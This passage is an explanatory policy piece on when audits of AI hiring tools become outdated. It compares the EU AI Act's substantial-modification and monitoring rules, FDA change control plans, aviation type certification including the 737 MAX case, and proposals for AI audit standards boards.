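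The supermarket's best option is probably a combination. The provider would test each version against the audited one, the supermarket would track who is applying, and the audit would expire on a fixed date in case both missed something.

### What the EU counts as a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act both lists events that require a new assessment and requires monitoring. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include hiring tools. Before selling such a system, the provider has to carry out a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers do this assessment themselves, without an outside body, for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring. A new assessment under the Act is therefore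 often not an independent audit.

Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3*, defines the term. Applying it takes three steps:

1. Did somebody change the AI system after it went on the market or into use? If not, there is no modification.
2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial assessment? If so, the modification isn't substantial.
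3. Does the change affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements, or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it? Either is enough.

The European Commission's *Recital 128* page treats an AI system as new after, for example, a change of operating system or software architecture. Article 43(4) makes an exception for changes to systems that keep learning in use, if the provider determined those changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

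CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) tries out the definition on a retailer's hiring tool. CERRE is a Brussels research centre, and the series received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. If the retailer starts using the tool to decide on promotions, feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. The paper finds smaller changes harder to classify:

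- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cutoff, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version.

Any of these changes could affect who gets an interview. Whether a change requires a new audit depends partly on what the provider wrote in its initial assessment, so providers have a reason to describe future changes broadly.

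The twelve updates could easily fall outside the definition. If the provider had planned monthly retraining, none of them would count as substantial. If it hadn't, somebody would have to show that an update affected compliance, which would be difficult because the Act sets no minimum impact ratio and the definition doesn't specify whether to add small changes together.

Official guidance may resolve some of this. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 covered only which systems are high-risk. In June, CERRE described guidelines on substantial modification as still in preparation.

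*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers more time by postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to hiring tools and other Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation didn't postpone Article 43 or the monitoring duty in Article 72, but both concern only high-risk systems, so they will have little effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply. The definition of a substantial modification stayed the same.

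### Changes that the definition misses

The definition covers only changes to the AI system, so it leaves out much of what can make an audit out of date. Even if the tool stays the same, recruiters may begin to approve every recommendation, a manager may drop the second interview, or different people may apply.

The definition can also miss the effect of one system on another. CERRE imagines a hospital in which software from one vendor scores patients' risk before surgery, and another vendor's system uses that score to set how closely they are monitored afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its score on newer data, which makes the score more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor's change plan covers this update. Suppose the second system monitors patients closely if they score above 10%, and the update lowers some patients' scores from 11% to 9%. The second system will now monitor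 those patients less closely, although nobody has changed it or tested it with the new scores.

Article 72 fills part of this gap. It requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies. If it doesn't, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw or disable it. A change in the applicants could therefore lead to a correction, even though it wouldn't require a new conformity assessment.

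This is difficult because deployers hold much of the data, as the Barcelona audit showed. Article 26 requires them to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to inform the provider where relevant. They must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. A supermarket that kept its logs for only six months would have none from the spring by December. An auditor could calculate the current impact ratio but couldn't find out when it had fallen.

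Logs also rarely record characteristics such as ethnicity. The European Union's 2026 amendments allow, but don't require, deployers of high-risk systems to process such sensitive data to detect bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow safeguards. The amendments also dropped a planned binding template for providers' monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for hiring tools apply. Providers will need to agree with their customers well before then on what data to share.

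### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new clearance from the FDA if a change could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since Congress changed the law in 2022, the FDA has had explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain:

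- a *description of modifications*, which lists the specific changes, such as retraining the model to work with a new scanner
- a *modification protocol*, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, and what results it must achieve
- an *impact assessment*, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together

The changes have to stay within the device's intended use, and the manufacturer can't release a version under the plan if it fails the tests.

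An early example is Caption Guidance, software that shows people without specialist training how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and its 2021 action plan on AI highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change control plan.

A similar plan for the hiring tool could allow monthly retraining as long as each version's impact ratio stayed within 0.05 of the audited version's. The provider could then have released the first three updates but not the fourth, which would have brought the total change to 0.06. If the plan had compared each version with the previous one, all twelve updates would have passed.

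There is little evidence on how well these plans work. By 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, and only a small minority had a plan. Many of the others predate the 2022 law, so the low share doesn't show that manufacturers dislike the plans. Manufacturers record changes made under a plan in their own files instead of submitting them for review, so outsiders can't easily count the changes or check the results.

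A plan also needs a good baseline. In *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) examined the public summaries for 692 devices and found that only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests. A hospital that reads one of the other summaries can't tell from it whether its own patients are similar in race or ethnicity to the people tested.

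The FDA's plans and the EU's exception for predetermined changes are similar, but the FDA reviews a plan before a manufacturer can use it. Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool would write its own plan and judge whether it was good enough.

### What aviation does differently

Aviation regulators have controlled design changes for decades. They certify a design, called a *type*, and every aircraft of that type has to match it. Under US rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics that matter for airworthiness, such as weight, strength and reliability. All other changes are major. If a major change is also "significant", the manufacturer generally has to meet current safety rules for the parts the change affects, instead of those that applied when the type was first certified. The most extensive changes require a new type certificate.

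A change is significant if, for example, the assumptions behind the original certification are no longer valid. The regulator also has to consider each change together with earlier relevant changes. Auditors of AI systems could borrow both ideas. The supermarket's audit report could list its assumptions, such as a cutoff of 70, a similar mix of applicants, and recruiters who check the shortlist. The supermarket would need a new audit if any of these stopped being true, including the assumptions about people, which the EU's definition leaves out.

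These rules didn't prevent the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. US regulators certified the first 737 in 1967, and in 2017 they certified the MAX as an amendment to the same type certificate. The MAX had larger engines, which affected its handling, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail further. In 2018 and 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

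The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, found in 2019 that the certification documents hadn't evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. It recommended that regulators assess every change in the context of the whole aircraft. US accident investigators also found that Boeing's safety assessment hadn't adequately considered how several simultaneous alarms would affect pilots. Aviation's change control therefore had some of the same gaps as AI audits, despite having much more detailed rules.

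However, AI systems differ from aircraft in several ways. Engineers can often trace which parts of an aircraft a new component affects, but retraining a model can alter any of its decisions. Job applicants differ from one shop to the next, while air behaves the same way in every country. Recruiters need no licence to use a hiring tool, whereas airline pilots need training on the type of aircraft they fly. A software provider can also update every customer's system overnight, while an aircraft design may stay in production for years with few major changes.

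### The cost of getting the trigger wrong

Strict triggers can delay improvements. Suppose the provider discovers a fault that makes the tool wrongly reject ten qualified applicants a week. If the fix has to wait six weeks for a new audit, the tool will wrongly reject another 60 people. Providers might also save up fixes for one large release a year, which would be harder to test.

The FDA avoids some of these delays by generally letting manufacturers install routine cybersecurity patches without a new review. An audit rule could let providers release any urgent fix immediately and require an audit within 30 days. But fixes can also cause harm. Boeing added MCAS to help the 737 MAX meet a handling requirement, and MCAS contributed to two fatal crashes. An exemption should therefore depend on how much a change can affect and how easily the provider can reverse it, not on whether the provider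 calls it a safety fix.

The AI Act's transitional rule may also discourage improvements. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, a hiring tool that is on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling new copies of it. A provider could therefore lose the exemption by redesigning the tool to reduce bias. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but the amendments set no such deadline for tools that private employers use.

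Deployers have a similar reason to hesitate. If the supermarket makes a substantial modification itself, it legally becomes the tool's provider, with a provider's duties. The amendments make this less daunting by requiring the original provider to share technical documentation and known failures and to give access for testing. CERRE worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users of general-purpose AI into providers, for instance if personnel staff ask a chatbot to compare candidates. The companies that supported its work have an interest in that argument, but the problem is real, because a general chatbot has no initial assessment for hiring with which to compare a later version.

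When the triggers for a new audit are loose, the harm is less visible because people keep trusting a certificate for a system that has changed. If a change plan allowed the provider to "retrain and adjust the model as needed", one assessment could cover years of updates.

Running a quick test on every version would ease this trade-off. The provider could release an update once it passed the test on the stored applications, and the audit firm would return only if a version failed or one of the listed assumptions stopped being true. This would work best if the audit firm kept the stored applications secret, so the provider couldn't tune the tool to them.

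### Keeping the criteria up to date

An audit can also become inadequate when the standard it used goes out of date. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AutoGPT. People had assumed that a model that only produced text couldn't carry out multi-step projects. In early 2023, AutoGPT and similar programs carried out such projects by linking several copies of a language model. The paper argues that no internal audit of the model had foreseen or tested for this risk.

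Official standards change slowly. Japan's government published standards for auditing computer systems in 1985. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) lists revisions in 1996, 2004, 2018 and 2023. The European Union cited late technical standards as a main reason for postponing its rules for high-risk AI systems.

Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board, which would revise audit standards as systems and risks change. One example they draw on is the US Financial Accounting Standards Board, which issues guidance when new accounting questions arise. Companies, auditors, regulators and members of the public, including people harmed by AI systems, would take part. The board would base its standards on broad principles and add more detailed rules that it could change quickly. Manheim and colleagues warn that a fixed numerical limit encourages companies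 to get as close to it as they can.

The board's standards would cover both the finished product and how a company develops and monitors its systems. Auditors would also have to report serious failures that the company fixed during the audit. Otherwise a company could use the audit to find its mistakes, correct only those, and appear never to have made any.

Such a board could have helped in New York, where auditors of scoring tools have to use the median score as the cutoff even if the employer interviews only the top few applicants. If the law had referred to the board's current standard, the board could have told auditors to use the employer's real cutoff.

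The argument for a board relies mainly on comparisons with other industries. Manheim and colleagues leave open who would pay for it, how it would be governed and whether it would license auditors. They want AI companies to take part, because companies are more likely to follow standards they helped write, but they acknowledge that a board wouldn't by itself stop industry from gaining too much influence.

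Good standards also need competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US public companies. The new body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and could fine auditors or withdraw their credentials. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy at OpenAI, has also founded Averi, an organisation to set standards for AI audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Averi could develop methods sooner than a public body, but companies would have no legal duty to follow them.

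*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) is more sceptical of formal standards, because companies look for loopholes in them and ethical questions depend on context. It calls for informal audits by outsiders, including civil society groups, to help expose harms that no standard covers yet. Outsiders may well find new problems first, but without a shared criterion it is hard to compare their results or require a company to act on them. A board could use their findings to decide what to revise.

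With each revision, the board would have to decide whether existing systems must meet the new version. If it raised the benchmark for impact ratios from 0.8 to 0.85, the supermarket's tool, at 0.83, would fail without having changed. Aviation regulators generally let older designs keep their original rules until a significant change, which is how a 1967 certificate could still matter in 2017. The board could instead set a deadline for every system to meet the new version, and auditors would have to state which version they had used.
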